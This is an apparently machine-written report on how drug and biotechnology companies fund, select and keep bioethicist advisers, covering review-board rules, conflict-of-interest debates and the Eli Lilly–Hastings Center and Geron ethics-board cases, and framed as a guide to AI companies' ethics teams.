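# Industry and institutional co-optation of bioethicists, and what it predicts for AI companies' ethics and safety teams

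## Who bioethicists are, who pays them and what co-optation means

Bioethicists work on moral questions in medicine and the life sciences as university scholars, hospital consultants, members of committees that review research, or advisers to companies. Drug and biotechnology firms have hired them as advisers since the 1990s. Critics call this co-optation, meaning that an organisation protects itself from its critics or overseers by taking them in. Defenders answer that an adviser inside a company can change its conduct in ways an outsider cannot. AI companies now employ ethics and safety staff in a similar position, paid by the firm whose plans they assess. Judging whether the record of bioethicists predicts that of AI ethics and safety teams requires knowing what bioethicists do, where their money comes from, and what would show that the money or the hiring had changed their advice.

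### How the field arose

The word "bioethics" is older than the profession. The German theologian Fritz Jahr used it in 1927 for a duty to treat all living beings as ends in themselves, according to *Pharmacovigilance and bioethics*, but it became common only in the 1970s, after a series of scandals in American medical research.

Henry Beecher, a professor of anaesthesiology at Harvard, started the public argument about the ethics of experiments on people. In the spring of 1965 Beecher told a group of journalists in rural Michigan that ethical breaches in such experiments were close to universal, and described 18 examples. The drug company Upjohn had convened the meeting, so the field's founding exposé was first presented at an industry event. Harkness, Lederer and Wikler recount in *Laying ethical foundations for clinical research* that newspapers ran the story, colleagues accused Beecher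 of breaking professional etiquette, and the *Journal of the American Medical Association* rejected a written version. *The New England Journal of Medicine* printed it in 1966 with 22 examples. Beecher withheld the researchers' names to spare them prosecution. The paper helped bring about federal rules, although Beecher doubted that fully informed consent was obtainable and did not favour review committees, believing that a conscientious investigator protected patients better.

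In February 1966, a few months before Beecher's paper came out, the US Surgeon General asked hospitals and universities to set up review boards, according to *Trends in the Use of Common Words and Patient-Centric Language*. Legislation came only after a worse scandal. From 1932 to 1972 the US Public Health Service followed 399 Black men with syphilis around Tuskegee, Alabama, to observe the untreated disease. Researchers told the men that they had "bad blood" and did not offer them penicillin even after it had proved effective, as the sociologist Sarah Babb describes in *Regulating Human Research* (2020). The reporter Jean Heller exposed the study in July 1972, which *Why Human Subjects Research Protection Is Important* treats as a turning point.

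Congress responded with the National Research Act, which became law on 12 July 1974. It authorised federal regulations on research with human subjects and created a national commission to identify the ethical principles behind them. Three of the commission's eleven members were physicians and three were lawyers. Only one, Albert Jonsen of the University of California at San Francisco, had "bioethics" in his job title. The commission published three principles in *The Belmont Report* in 1979. Respect for persons means treating people as able to decide for themselves and protecting those who cannot, and in practice it requires informed consent. Beneficence requires researchers to weigh risks against benefits. Justice concerns who bears the burdens of research and who gains from it, and so governs the choice of subjects.

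Institutions formed to address these questions. The Hastings Center, an independent research institute in New York State, was founded in 1969 and started its journal, the *Hastings Center Report*, in 1971. The obstetrician André Hellegers founded the Kennedy Institute in Washington at about the same time. In 1976 the New Jersey Supreme Court, ruling on the care of Karen Ann Quinlan, directed hospitals to form ethics committees that could settle hard cases before they reached a judge. In 1992 the body that accredits American hospitals began requiring them to have a way to handle moral conflicts in patient care. The share of US hospitals with an ethics committee rose from 1% in 1983 to over 90% by 2001, according to the literature review *Hospital/clinical ethics committees' notion*.

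Bioethics still had no general accreditation when the philosopher Lisa Rasmussen (2006) surveyed the field's work for industry in *Bioethics Consultation for Pharmaceutical Corporations*. Bioethicists had not agreed on whether such work was permissible, let alone on standards for it. Hospital consultants have since gained a voluntary certificate. *It's Worth What You Can Sell It for* (Wasserman, Brummett and Navin, 2023) reported on 133 of these consultants, of whom 38 held the certificate. A company looking for an ethics adviser therefore chooses from a loosely defined group, and no licensing body decides who belongs to it.

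### What a review board can refuse

The regulations under the 1974 Act required a committee to review federally funded research on people. In the United States this committee is called an institutional review board (IRB), and many other countries call it a research ethics committee. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) applies its own, similar rules to trials of the products it regulates, regardless of who funds the trials.

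The Department of Health and Human Services' *Amended Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018) requires an institutional review board to have at least five members. At least one must have mainly scientific concerns, at least one must have mainly non-scientific concerns, and at least one must have no tie to the institution, either personally or through close family. The rule reserves no seat for a bioethicist. FDA's *Institutional Review Boards Frequently Asked Questions* (2025) mentions ethicists, lawyers and clergy as people who have filled the non-scientific place, for which nurses and pharmacists do not qualify.

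A board can approve a study, require changes to it, or reject it. To approve a study, the board must find that the researchers have minimized the risks, that the remaining risks are reasonable given the likely benefits and knowledge, that the selection of subjects is fair, and that the researchers will seek consent properly. Approval at a full meeting takes a majority of the members present. A member with a conflict of interest may take part in the review only to supply information. The board can suspend a study that departs from the board's conditions or causes unexpected serious harm.

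The board gets its power from a short clause that lets the institution's own officials block a study the board has approved, but forbids them to approve one it has not. A dean who wants the grant money therefore cannot lawfully get around a refusal from the board responsible for the study.

The boards' power has limits. One experienced member can approve some low-risk research alone, but only the full board can refuse a study. When boards weigh a study's risks, HHS instructs them not to count the possible long-range effects of applying the new knowledge, such as effects on public policy. FDA rules do not stop a sponsor from submitting a refused study to another board, although the second board should receive the first one's written reasons.

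In the late 1990s, paid administrators began to take over much of the boards' work from faculty volunteers. The FDA now plans to establish a single board of record for industry trials that run at several sites. BioCentury's *Tracking FDA's TrialBlazer reforms* (2026) reports that this would need formal rulemaking.

A bioethicist who advises a company has none of these powers. The company may follow the advice, ignore it or never ask for it, and no federal rule lets the adviser veto a decision. The adviser can influence the company only through persuasion or the embarrassment that a public resignation would cause.

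### Who pays, and who can stop paying

*Bioethics as a Governance Practice* argues that how people organise and fund bioethical work significantly affects what counts as bioethics, so money shapes the field even before any question of bias comes up. For an individual bioethicist, the more pressing question is who could cut off their income after they give an unwelcome opinion.

| Form of payment | Who pays | Who can end it |
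|---|---|---|
| University salary | The university | The university, though tenure makes dismissal hard |
| Hospital salary | The hospital or hospital group | Its executives |
| Consulting fee | The company that wants advice | The company, by not calling again |
| Advisory board seat | The company | The company, by replacing the member or dissolving the board |
| Gift or grant to a centre | A company, foundation or private donor | The donor, by withholding the next one |
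| Fee for reviewing research | The sponsor or research institution pays the board, which may pay its members | The sponsor, by taking its next study elsewhere; the board, by dropping a member |

Hospital pay is the best documented of these. Among the consultants whom Wasserman and colleagues surveyed in 2020, 46 full-time ethicists earned about $136,000 a year on average. Others had part of their time bought out of another job, billed by the hour (about $171 on average) or drew a retainer of $83 to more than $11,000 a month. Nearly a quarter were unpaid. The sample came largely from an academic-leaning email list, and the response rate was probably low, so these figures describe the better-connected part of the field. Even so, they show that people called "hospital ethicists" differ widely in how much they depend on the hospital. A physician who gives four unpaid hours a week has no ethics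 salary to lose, while a full-time ethicist does. According to figures in Health Care Ethics USA, full-time ethicists in Catholic hospitals most often report to the executive in charge of the organisation's religious mission (58.8%) and sometimes to the chief executive (20%).

According to Rasmussen, bioethicists may advise a company by giving an opinion on research it is considering, serving on a standing ethics board, or writing an analysis of a particular issue. Firms guard their research plans closely, so much of this advice stays confidential, and outsiders can seldom compare what the adviser recommended with what the company did.

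A donor to a university centre does not employ its scholars and cannot dismiss them, but a director who hopes for a second gift has a reason to care what they publish. Not all such money comes from firms with a product at stake. For example, the Greenwall Foundation's grant *Healthcare Ethics Consultation (HEC) in U.S. Hospitals* is for research on the quality of hospital ethics consultation. A foundation can decline to renew a grant, as a company can, but it has less obvious reason to prefer one answer.

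Babb reports that in 2018 the largest for-profit board charged $1,864 to review a study, plus $1,076 for each principal investigator. FDA guidance allows boards to pay their members as long as the pay does not depend on a favourable decision. This addresses the individual member's incentive on a given vote, but the board as a business still needs sponsors to come back.

Many bioethicists draw on more than one of these sources. Over half of the hospital consultants in the 2020 survey also held academic posts. The size of a fee is a poor guide to the pressure it puts on the recipient, because a freelance consultant who loses a contract may lose most of their income, while a tenured professor loses only some extra income.

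### Co-optation, and three things it is not

The sociologist Philip Selznick gave "co-optation" its academic meaning in *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949), a study of the Tennessee Valley Authority. Congress created the Authority in 1933 to build dams, generate electricity and develop a poor farming region. Selznick defined co-optation as absorbing new elements into an organisation's leadership or policy-making to avert threats to its stability or existence. He called it formal when people receive visible positions and a share of the responsibility but little real power. In informal co-optation, an organisation quietly gives a real say to outsiders strong enough to demand one.

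The Authority's farm programme was Selznick's main example of the informal kind. The Authority's leaders needed local allies, so they handed much of the programme to the region's agricultural colleges, which had close ties to established farmers. This won the Authority political protection and gave the colleges influence over its policy, including how much land around the new reservoirs would stay in public hands. The Authority also came into conflict with other federal agencies that had different aims for land and for poorer farmers. Historians and sociologists still argue over the case. *Power Plays*, a later reanalysis, emphasises New Deal conflicts and outright domination. The concept has lasted despite the dispute, and *Power Relations across Organizations and Fields* (2021) credits Selznick's book with leading scholars to study organisations as places of political struggle.

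In Selznick's account, the outsiders changed the organisation that absorbed them. Defenders of company bioethics could fairly cite this, but the colleges had money, staff and voters behind them before the Authority approached them. A bioethicist on an advisory board usually has only a reputation, which looks much closer to formal co-optation. Everyday usage has also drifted towards the critics' sense. DocMcKee's *Cooptation definition*, a sociology glossary, describes bringing dissenters into influential positions, which neutralises opposition. In this report, the word covers any absorption of critics or overseers that protects the organisation from them, whether or not anyone intends it.

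Bribery differs from co-optation because it needs a deal in which both sides knowingly exchange a sum of money for a particular opinion. Rasmussen concedes that confidentiality could hide such a deal but thinks it unlikely, since a favourable opinion may be worth little to a company and exposure would do it serious harm. A conflict of interest exists as soon as a bioethicist takes a fee from a firm whose research he or she will judge, even if the judgement is impeccable. Ordinary persuasion is harder to tell apart from co-optation, since an adviser who sees unpublished safety data may rightly become less worried about a trial. One rough check is whether the same reasons, laid out in full, would also persuade a competent person whom the company does not pay.

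Co-optation can happen without anybody changing their mind. In one version, which Rasmussen calls "cherry picking", a company reads the literature, finds a bioethicist whose published views suit it, and asks for an honest opinion. Suppose that 40 out of 100 bioethicists would approve of a certain trial. Five advisers drawn at random would all approve about one time in a hundred. Five drawn from the 40 would all sincerely approve every time. This selection effect requires no pressure or bad faith, but the company must be able to predict bioethicists' opinions, which seem to be predictable. In *Bioethicists Today* (2024), a survey of 824 American bioethicists, respondents' underlying moral commitments predicted their views on particular issues.

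### What would count as evidence

Evidence of co-optation would be advice that differs from what someone the company had neither paid nor chosen would have said on the same question. This comparison is necessary because, as Rasmussen observes, no later test shows whether moral advice was correct, whereas a doctor's prediction can prove wrong.

The two sets of advice could differ because payment changes what a given person recommends, or because selection changes who gets asked. Making pay independent of the verdict might remove the effect of payment without changing the effect of selection. The advice could also differ because one adviser has better information, so a fair comparison would give both the same documents. The choice of comparison group matters too, because bioethicists' views differ from those of the American public in important ways, and an adviser who is typical of the profession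 may still be far from what patients would say. Even a good comparison would miss some of what critics fear, such as an adviser who gives sound advice in private but keeps quiet in public when the company ignores it.

Nobody is likely to run that ideal comparison inside a real company, so the case for and against co-optation rests on six kinds of partial evidence. Arguments about incentives can make influence plausible but can't show how often it occurs. Case reports describe what happened to particular people, and the disputes that become public are probably not typical. Surveys and counts measure how common financial ties are, often from self-reports, but don't show whether those ties changed anyone's advice. Historical and observational studies follow institutions over many years, while laws, markets and staff all change at once. Audits and undercover tests show how a board handles a real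 or invented proposal, but usually cover only a few boards. Experiments can isolate the effect of payment by assigning it at random, but the participants are usually not bioethicists and have much less at stake than a career.

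## How a funder or employer could shape ethics advice

Carl Elliott, a philosopher at the University of Minnesota who also trained as a physician, has been a persistent critic of paid ethics advice. In *Pharma Buys a Conscience* (2001), he described the consulting fees, board seats and gifts that drug and biotechnology companies were giving bioethicists, and asked how anyone could trust people on the payroll of the firms they were supposed to assess. He followed it with *Six Problems with Pharma-Funded Bioethics* (2004). In *Should Journals Publish Industry-Funded Bioethics Articles?* (2005), he extended the question to medical journals, which had begun to print work such as an Eli Lilly-funded paper on the ethics of recruiting homeless people for research. His main point is that nobody could tell if money had changed an ethicist's opinion, so his argument doesn't depend on catching a bioethicist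 in a lie.

### Why a bought opinion is hard to detect

Thomas Donaldson, who directed the ethics program at the Wharton School, compared ethics consultants to outside auditors. Companies pay their own auditors, who stay honest because clients pay for a reputation for integrity.

Elliott thinks this comparison fails. If an accountant approves false books, a second accountant can find the false entries in the same records. Ethicists have no such records, and they start from different religions, theories and politics and may change their minds whenever they like. An outsider therefore can't tell whether an ethicist changed position because of a good argument or a fee, or whether a company hired a consultant for integrity or for already agreeing with it.

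*Ethics in the Discipline(s) of Bioethics*, a paper in *HEC Forum*, illustrates the problem with a 2003 article by Dana Katz, Arthur Caplan and Jon Merz. The article criticised drug companies' gifts to doctors while the authors' centre at the University of Pennsylvania held an unrestricted grant from Pfizer. It concluded that small gifts influence doctors as well as large ones, so rules that only cap the size of gifts don't work, but it stopped short of calling for a ban. Careful scholars might have stopped there because the evidence on what a ban would do was thin, but so might scholars who preferred not to upset a donor. Readers cannot tell which happened, and the authors may not be able to either.

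If this argument is right, influence would be hard to see in a single case, but that doesn't mean influence occurs. It might also still be visible across many cases. If papers by funded authors favoured industry much more often than papers by unfunded authors on the same questions, the pattern would be noticeable even if no individual paper looked suspicious. The pattern alone would not show whether payment changed the funded authors' conclusions or they already favoured industry.

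The comparison with auditors soon became harder to defend. The energy company Enron collapsed in December 2001, after its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved accounts that hid large debts. Congress responded in July 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which set up a board to inspect auditors and barred them from selling most kinds of consulting to the companies they audit. *What is Wrong with “Ethics for Sale”?* (2007), which compares bioethicists with lawyers and accountants, discusses the dispute over how independent auditors were before the Act. The Enron case showed that reputation had not been enough to keep auditors honest, even though other accountants could check their work. Donaldson's point still has some force where bioethicists publish their advice and colleagues can attack it, but much less where the advice is confidential.

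### Judges, lawyers and scholars

Elliott's other argument would hold even if money never changed anyone's opinion. A police officer who takes money to overlook a speeding offence, and then writes the ticket anyway, has still accepted a bribe. If corporate litigants paid judges, the public would soon stop trusting the judges, however fair their rulings. Elliott thinks bioethicists' credibility similarly depends on the public believing that they have no financial stake in what they examine.

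Rasmussen agrees that even a completely scrupulous consultant can lose credibility this way. She expects the damage to fall mainly on the profession, because the FDA does more than bioethicists to protect patients from unsafe products. *Pharma Owns Bioethics*, an unsigned reply in Bioethics Today to Elliott's 2005 article, suggests that any public wariness came largely from Elliott's own articles. Neither side offered a measurement of public trust.

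A more radical answer is that nobody is impartial to begin with. Evan DeRenzo, a hospital ethicist who charged Janssen Pharmaceuticals by the hour to review research plans and help write policy, told Elliott that "objectivity is a myth" and that everyone cares how their work turns out. *Industry Funding and Partiality in Bioethics*, by the philosopher Rob MacDougall (2013), makes a fuller argument. Some bioethicists believe their field should take sides, usually with the poor or the vulnerable, so they can hardly object to colleagues merely for being partial. If a bioethicist is more like a public interest lawyer than a judge, taking money from the party one represents is unremarkable. MacDougall concluded that the field should not exclude industry-funded scholars while it still disagrees about the role of bioethicists. He later added that he was not recommending that anyone take industry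 money.

Elliott, in *On Pharma-Funded Ethicists*, replied that people don't stop taking showers because they will never be perfectly clean. Conflict-of-interest rules are meant to stop financial interests from compromising professional duties, and scholars have such duties whether or not they resemble judges. The philosopher Nicholas Evans (2013), in *Being and Becoming Compromised*, distinguished being partial, which means having strong opinions, from being compromised, which happens when money threatens to replace the reasons a person gives in public with reasons they don't give. Kelly Hills (2013), in *Corruption in a Bioethics Free-For-All*, pointed out that bioethicists also help write policy, which makes them partly lawmakers, and few people would let lawmakers take fees from the parties they regulate.

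MacDougall answered some of this by arguing that people who work for governments and charities also shade their opinions, for instance by taking cautious, mainstream positions that help their careers. That is plausible, but some interests are still stronger or more visible than others. A court knows which client a lawyer represents, but Elliott's most persuasive examples involve people who don't know about a bioethicist's ties to industry, such as students whose ethics teacher consults for the company under discussion, or a university that appoints someone to a review board without realising that drug companies pay that person. The judge analogy therefore fits a bioethicist who reviews research or comments in the press better than one who gives a company private advice, though in practice the same person often does both.

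The social ethicist Laurie Zoloth raised an objection that is harder for Elliott to answer. Hospitals pay ethicists for their opinions too, she said in the newsletter article *Bioethicists turn critical spotlight on themselves*, and "all money comes from somewhere." *Ethics in the Discipline(s) of Bioethics* replies that tenure protects many university hospital ethicists, and that drug companies have earned more distrust by hiding trial results and paying doctors to sign articles that the companies wrote. This explains why the public might trust a hospital's ethicist more, but it doesn't show that a hospital's money has less effect on advice. Jon Hendrix, who consulted for two community hospital systems, said in the same newsletter article that some hospitals had picked a consultant they knew would agree with them.

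### The Brody task force, pay limits and disclosure

In 2001 the two main American bioethics societies set up a task force on consulting for companies. *Bioethics Consultation in the Private Sector* (Brody, Dubbler and colleagues, 2002) presented its conclusions in the *Hastings Center Report*, without the endorsement of either society. Elliott attacked the report in the *London Review of Books*, writing that it accepted for-profit consulting, and even advertising for it, on the grounds that companies lacked the "internal resources" to deal with ethical issues. Eight of the ten authors had done this kind of consulting. They declined to name the companies or the sums, despite the journal's disclosure policy. The societies' presidents at the time were working for two biotechnology firms, Geron and DNA Sciences. *Who Will Watch the Watchers?* (Youngner and Arnold, 2002) called the report's publication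 a troubling moment for the field.

The authors' ties don't refute their reasoning, which has to be judged on its merits. One arrangement discussed in the report would limit the consultant to background analyses that identify the ethical issues and the company's possible responses. In a longer 2005 article, Rasmussen argued that such work, if strictly confidential, would remove most of the conflict of interest as well as the danger of cherry-picking. The company could not buy a verdict or display a famous name. *Ethics in the Discipline(s) of Bioethics* objects that a competent research assistant could compile the same arguments from the literature. Companies that want serious advice want a recommendation, and once the consultant makes one, the conflict of interest returns.

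For consultants who do make recommendations, Rasmussen proposed a standard daily fee, limits on how long anyone can work for one company, and disclosure. With a standard fee, a consultant who objected to one company's conduct could leave and earn the same elsewhere. The fee would also have to be low enough that nobody would change their advice to keep it. The *HEC Forum* paper counters that the same fee matters more to some people than to others. An extra $1,000 for a few days' work each quarter would matter little to a prominent professor, but a lot to a junior one who teaches summer courses for $2,000 to $3,000 each to pay the mortgage. Even with a time limit, the consultant would want a good reference for the next company. The paper concludes that only a token payment, similar to jury-duty pay, would remove the pressure.

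Donaldson and Rasmussen both warn that experienced people would consult much less if nobody paid them. The *HEC Forum* paper calls this doubtful because senior academics have the most time for unpaid work. But a ban on fees would leave other rewards in place. Zoloth had seen bioethicists who took no money still gain publications, career advantages, and access to powerful people and secret information.

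Disclosure has the opposite weakness, since it leaves the payment in place and makes the reader judge its effect. Elliott complained that disclosures seldom gave amounts, so a reader could not tell an author who received $100 from one who received hundreds of thousands. Even with the figure, the reader wouldn't know how much to discount the argument. Rasmussen hopes that authors who expect suspicious readers will check their own reasoning more carefully. But Fossett notes in *Disclosure Doesn't Eliminate Conflict of Interest* that disclosure could also make advice worse, because advisers may exaggerate to make up for the scepticism they expect. Disclosure does at least let outsiders count financial ties.

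### What insiders say they can change

Besides claiming a right to be paid, defenders of consulting argue that ethicists have to leave the university and visit the boardroom to understand the problems that executives and industry scientists face. The Center for Genetics and Society's *bioethic inc* lists this among the standard arguments. Caplan told Nell Boyce, in *And now, ethics for sale?* (2001), that much of the most controversial science happens inside private companies. Supporters credited bioethicists with practical improvements such as better consent forms for patients.

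They also compared consultants to ombudsmen, whom newspapers pay to criticise their coverage. The comparison shows that an employer can sometimes pay for honest criticism. But an ombudsman publishes the criticism, so readers can see whether it is tough and whether the newspaper responds. Outsiders can't do the same with a consultant bound by a confidentiality agreement.

Elliott's friends in corporate consulting said that they had stopped unethical practices and would give examples if their contracts allowed it. Elliott answered in the *London Review of Books* that he had never read an industry-funded ethics article that criticised its funder. The anonymous author at Bioethics Today offered the Pfizer-funded article on gifts as a counterexample, since it attacked a marketing practice that Pfizer itself used. The author also could not think of any case in which industry money had changed a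 bioethicist's claims. Boyce reported that researchers at Caplan's centre were about to publish criticism of deCODE genetics, which had paid the centre to study its work in Iceland. These examples show that funded bioethicists sometimes criticise their funders, but funding could still make such criticism less frequent or gentler.

For *Lessons on Ethical Decision Making from the Bioscience Industry* (2006), Mackie, Taylor and colleagues conducted over 100 interviews with managers and executives at 13 bioscience companies about how the firms handled ethical questions. They acknowledged that interviewees might have given answers that made them look good. In *Industry and Bioethics* (2006), Boyd and Rogers added that the study did not establish what "ethics" meant to the companies, and that Mackie and colleagues had not discussed their own industry links. Mackie and colleagues replied in print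 that they had set out to describe the mechanisms companies used, such as ethics departments and advisory boards.

Interviews of this kind can show that a company has an ethics board, but not that the board changed anything. Confidentiality hides both the successes and the failures of insiders, so outsiders can't work out how often insiders succeed.

Insiders also lose their influence if they lose their position. Elliott argued that anyone with a financial interest in advising the powerful has a reason not to go beyond "the occasional whisper." An adviser might reasonably let small matters go in order to be heard on a large one, but the same reasoning can justify staying quiet every time, including on the large matter.

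### Choosing advisers and keeping them

Companies can also shape ethics advice without changing what any adviser says, by cherry-picking bioethicists who already agree with them. As a remedy, Rasmussen considered requiring companies to hire bioethicists who disagree with them, but doubted that this would produce anything except constant argument. Bioethicists can also choose companies that share their views. MacDougall remarked that Caplan seemed especially good at finding companies that supported causes Caplan already believed in.

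Suppose ten equally competent and honest ethicists have studied a new product, and three of them favour it. A company wants a panel of three. Of the 120 possible panels, one contains all three supporters and 21 contain two supporters and one critic, so a panel drawn at random would have a favourable majority about 18% of the time. If the company knows everyone's views and chooses the panel, it can get a favourable majority every time.

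Appointing three supporters might look suspicious, so the company can instead appoint two and a well-known critic, publish the critic's dissent, and still win the vote. Even if it picks only one supporter and draws the other two members at random from the remaining nine, the chance of a favourable majority rises from 18% to 42%.

Something similar can happen gradually in a permanent ethics staff. Imagine a team of constant size in which 30% of members are broadly favourable to the company's plans and 70% are critical. Each year 10% of the favourable members leave and 30% of the critical ones do. The company hires replacements without regard to their views, from a pool that is 30% favourable. Let *f* stand for the favourable share of the team. It stops changing when as many favourable people arrive as leave:

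0.10*f* = 0.30 × (0.10*f* + 0.30(1 − *f*))

The solution is *f* = 0.5625, or about 56%. In a team of 100, that means 56 favourable and 44 critical members. About six favourable and 13 critical members leave each year, and about six of their 19 replacements are favourable, so the share stays the same. If the favourable share starts at 30%, it reaches 34% after one year and 43% after four, and passes half in the ninth year, even though nobody changes their mind and the company hires fairly throughout.

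The team's eventual mix depends only on the hiring pool and the ratio between the two leaving rates. If 2% of favourable members and 6% of critical ones left each year, the team would still end up 56% favourable, but it would take much longer. Critics may leave because they are tired of losing arguments or have better offers, so this can happen without the employer firing them.

Both examples are illustrations rather than estimates, and they simplify by assuming that each person has a fixed view of the company's plans. They still show why asking current advisers whether they feel pressure is a poor test of the company's influence, since all of them could truthfully say no. A better test would compare the advisers who stayed with people who left or whom the company never invited.

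Donors can select in the same way. Critics told Boyce that companies won't fund a centre they expect to oppose their interests, and Eli Lilly ended its annual gift to the Hastings Center after the centre's journal criticised Prozac. A funder that withdraws money from centres that criticise it can make friendly centres larger and better staffed than the rest without persuading anyone.

### Narrowing the question

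Some bioethicists warned Boyce that company money could also shift which questions the profession thinks worth debating. Ronald Green, who chaired one company's ethics board, worried that the money might "reduce the critical edge of the field." A company that decides what to ask could still find an ethicist very useful, even if no one has pressured or selected that ethicist.

*Playing God?*, by the sociologist John Evans, gives a broader account of how this kind of narrowing happens. It follows the American debate over human genetic engineering from 1959 to 1995. In the early years, scientists and theologians argued about ends, such as whether people should try to improve the human species at all and what would count as an improvement. By the 1990s, participants in the public debate mostly took a short list of ends for granted, including respect for people's choices and avoiding harm. They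 asked whether a given technique was an acceptable means to those ends, for instance whether it would be safe and whether patients would consent. Following Max Weber, John Evans calls reasoning about the ends themselves "substantive", and reasoning that takes the ends as given and calculates the best means "formal".

Evans's explanation concerns government more than industry. Scientists who feared restrictive laws preferred oversight by advisory commissions. The unelected officials on those commissions could not easily defend a decision that rested on one religion's idea of a good life, so they needed a method that looked neutral and gave predictable answers. Bioethicists who reasoned from a few general principles could supply one, and they gained influence while theologians lost it. Officials had a use for this style of argument, so the people who practised it prospered without anyone having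 to bribe them, much as the favourable staff did in the retention example.

Some defenders of the newer style agree that the debate narrowed but think it should have, because a government in a country of many faiths should not choose ultimate ends for its citizens. *Ethics in the Discipline(s) of Bioethics* describes how reasonable people can agree on every fact of a case and still reach different conclusions because they weigh the same considerations differently. Asking whether a project is safe and respects consent may be the fairest way for such people to decide together.

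A second answer is that the principles are moral obligations in their own right, not merely rules about means. Tom Beauchamp and James Childress, whose textbook made four of them standard in medical ethics, treat them this way. A whole project can be unjust, and a bioethicist who applies the principle of justice seriously may tell an employer to stop. A third answer is that arguments about ends continued. The President's Council on Bioethics, which George W. Bush set up in 2001, spent much of its time discussing the purpose of human enhancement. Bioethicists who disliked its conclusions accused it of serving the administration's politics, which suggests why officials might prefer narrower questions.

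Evans's history covers one debate in one country, so it can't show that company money would have the same effect. But the same mechanism could easily operate inside a company. A firm that asks "How should we obtain consent for this trial?" will get useful and honest advice, but none about whether to develop the drug. Review boards already work under a similar limit, since a rule bars them from weighing long-range effects. To judge how much freedom a company's ethicists had, an outsider would need to see the questions they were asked as well as their answers, and check whether any of the questions could have led the company to abandon a project.

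## Cases of bioethicists in conflict with a funder or employer

Outsiders seldom learn how a company or university treats the bioethicists it pays until the two sides have a public dispute. Letters, emails and official findings are then released, and these sometimes show what the ethicist objected to and how the organisation responded. Carl Elliott was personally involved in two of the best-known disputes and has written more about them than anyone else, so it is important to know where documents or other people's accounts support his version.

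### Eli Lilly and the Hastings Center

In 2000 Eli Lilly, the maker of the antidepressant Prozac, was giving the Hastings Center $25,000 a year. Elliott reported that this was modest for the drug industry but the centre's largest annual corporate donation. That spring the *Hastings Center Report* published a special issue on Prozac, which Elliott had helped put together. David Healy, a psychiatrist and historian at the University of Wales, wrote one of its five articles on the drug and later described all five in *Academic Stalking and Brand Fascism* (2008). Two of the others suggested that Prozac worked so well that people without depression should be able to take it too, and two argued for limiting it to people with depression. Healy argued that Prozac was not especially effective and owed its reputation largely to unreported negative trials, concealed data on hazards and ghostwritten articles.

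Lilly ended the gift, explaining in a letter that it felt the journal had printed "biased and scientifically unfounded" information that might have misled patients. It was particularly critical of Healy's article. Healy had been writing about antidepressants and suicide since 1991, and Lilly had responded to that earlier work by inviting Healy to consult for the company. Healy thinks the 2000 article was received differently because it combined the safety question with an account of how companies market drugs.

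The editors had published the issue without regard to how Lilly would react. Some bioethicists found this encouraging because it showed that scholars could always turn down corporate money. Others thought the editors should never have had to choose between their independence and a gift, because editors who kept facing such choices would eventually decide in the funder's favour. Both views are reasonable. The centre lost a gift it could do without, and the editors kept their independence. A smaller centre that depended on one company would have had a much harder decision, and everyone else who took Lilly's money now knew that criticising the company could end their funding.

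In *Lessons in Conflict of Interest*, the psychologist James Coyne argued that the undisclosed interest in this case was Healy's, because Healy had been an expert witness in lawsuits against Lilly and the article did not mention it. Gregory Kaebnick, the journal's editor by October 2001, agreed in emails to Coyne that there had been a conflict of interest worth publishing. Kaebnick wrote that the journal had no official disclosure policy when it accepted the article, and that the conflict would not have disqualified the piece, but the editors would probably have added a note. The episode had prompted the journal's new disclosure policy. According to Coyne, the journal never told its readers so and did not take up his offer of a commentary.

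Elliott told Coyne that this missed the point, because Healy's article was not about Prozac and suicide. That overstates the case, since Coyne quotes Healy as writing that there were "good grounds" for believing Prozac could trigger suicidality. Healy answered that Coyne had consulted for several drug companies, including Lilly, and had links to a public relations agency that worked for Lilly. Readers therefore have reason to be careful with both men's accounts, but neither disputes that Lilly stopped the gift because of what the journal had printed.

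Healy lost a job later that year, and it remains unclear whether Lilly was involved. The Centre for Addiction and Mental Health in Toronto had chosen Healy to direct its mood disorders programme. At the end of November 2000, Healy gave a lecture there that mentioned worries about Prozac and suicide. About a week later, the centre withdrew the offer by email. Lilly had given the centre $1.5 million, and companies supplied 52% of the programme's funding. The centre denied that Lilly was involved and said its staff had found Healy's remarks "scientifically irresponsible". On accepting a legal settlement, Healy announced that drug companies had played no role in the centre's decision.

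Lilly's own files contain better evidence of pressure. Healy obtained 109 items from Lilly UK through a freedom of information request. One of them, as Healy reproduces it, describes a well-attended talk and adds, "Lesson no sponsor if Healy present in future." This shows that somebody at the company wanted to withhold sponsorship from meetings where Healy spoke, but not how often the company did so. A meeting organiser who learned of such a policy could drop a critic from the programme without being asked.

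### The ethics boards of Geron and Advanced Cell Technology

Geron, a biotechnology company in California, appointed its own ethicists. In the late 1990s it was paying scientists at three American universities to isolate human embryonic stem cells, which can develop into almost any tissue. Obtaining them meant destroying embryos. According to *Geron Corporation and the Role of Ethics Advice*, a Stanford business school teaching case (Eaton, Farquharson and Ozawa, 2004), executives expected a public argument, and senior managers suggested an outside board to evaluate the work. Thomas Okarma, the head of research, set up the board in 1998 with five members. One was Laurie Zoloth, the ethicist who said that all money comes from somewhere. *Absent federal oversight, stem cell companies police themselves* (Elias, 2001) reported that members received a small daily fee and expenses, and that the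 company did not have to follow their advice.

Two of the members described their work while giving evidence to President Clinton's advisers on stem-cell research at the National Bioethics Advisory Commission's *26th Meeting* (1999). Karen Lebacqz of the Pacific School of Religion said the board had written its public statement with no staff and "no time whatsoever". She drafted it the night before a meeting, and the others had about five hours to revise it.

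The theologian Ted Peters told the commission that the company had also given the board wrong information. Geron first said the scientists would use embryos that could not develop, but the board later learned that the embryos could, in principle, be implanted and become children. The board members settled for the argument that in practice nobody was going to implant them. This argument is respectable, and many people accept it about embryos left over from fertility treatment. But the board concluded that the research could go ahead even though a fact that had seemed morally important had turned out to be false. Peters's testimony doesn't show whether the members would have accepted the second argument so readily if they had first heard it from someone other than the company.

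The board's statement, *Research with Human Embryonic Stem Cells* (Lebacqz, Mendiola and colleagues, 1999), set six conditions for ethical research, including treating the embryonic tissue with respect, obtaining proper consent from the woman or couple, and paying attention to global justice. The board's five members agreed unanimously that scientists could do the research ethically if they met these conditions. All five had trained in religious as well as secular ethics, and religious opinion in the United States was deeply split on destroying embryos. Their agreement is therefore what one would expect if Geron had chosen sympathetic people, or if opponents of embryo research would have refused to serve.

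Lebacqz told the commission that because the research was privately funded, it took place among patents, shareholders and concern for profits, and that this was a primary reason to move it into government-funded programmes. Geron may not have liked hearing its own adviser tell federal officials in public that companies should not be left to do this work alone. In that respect the board was independent, even if its working conditions were poor.

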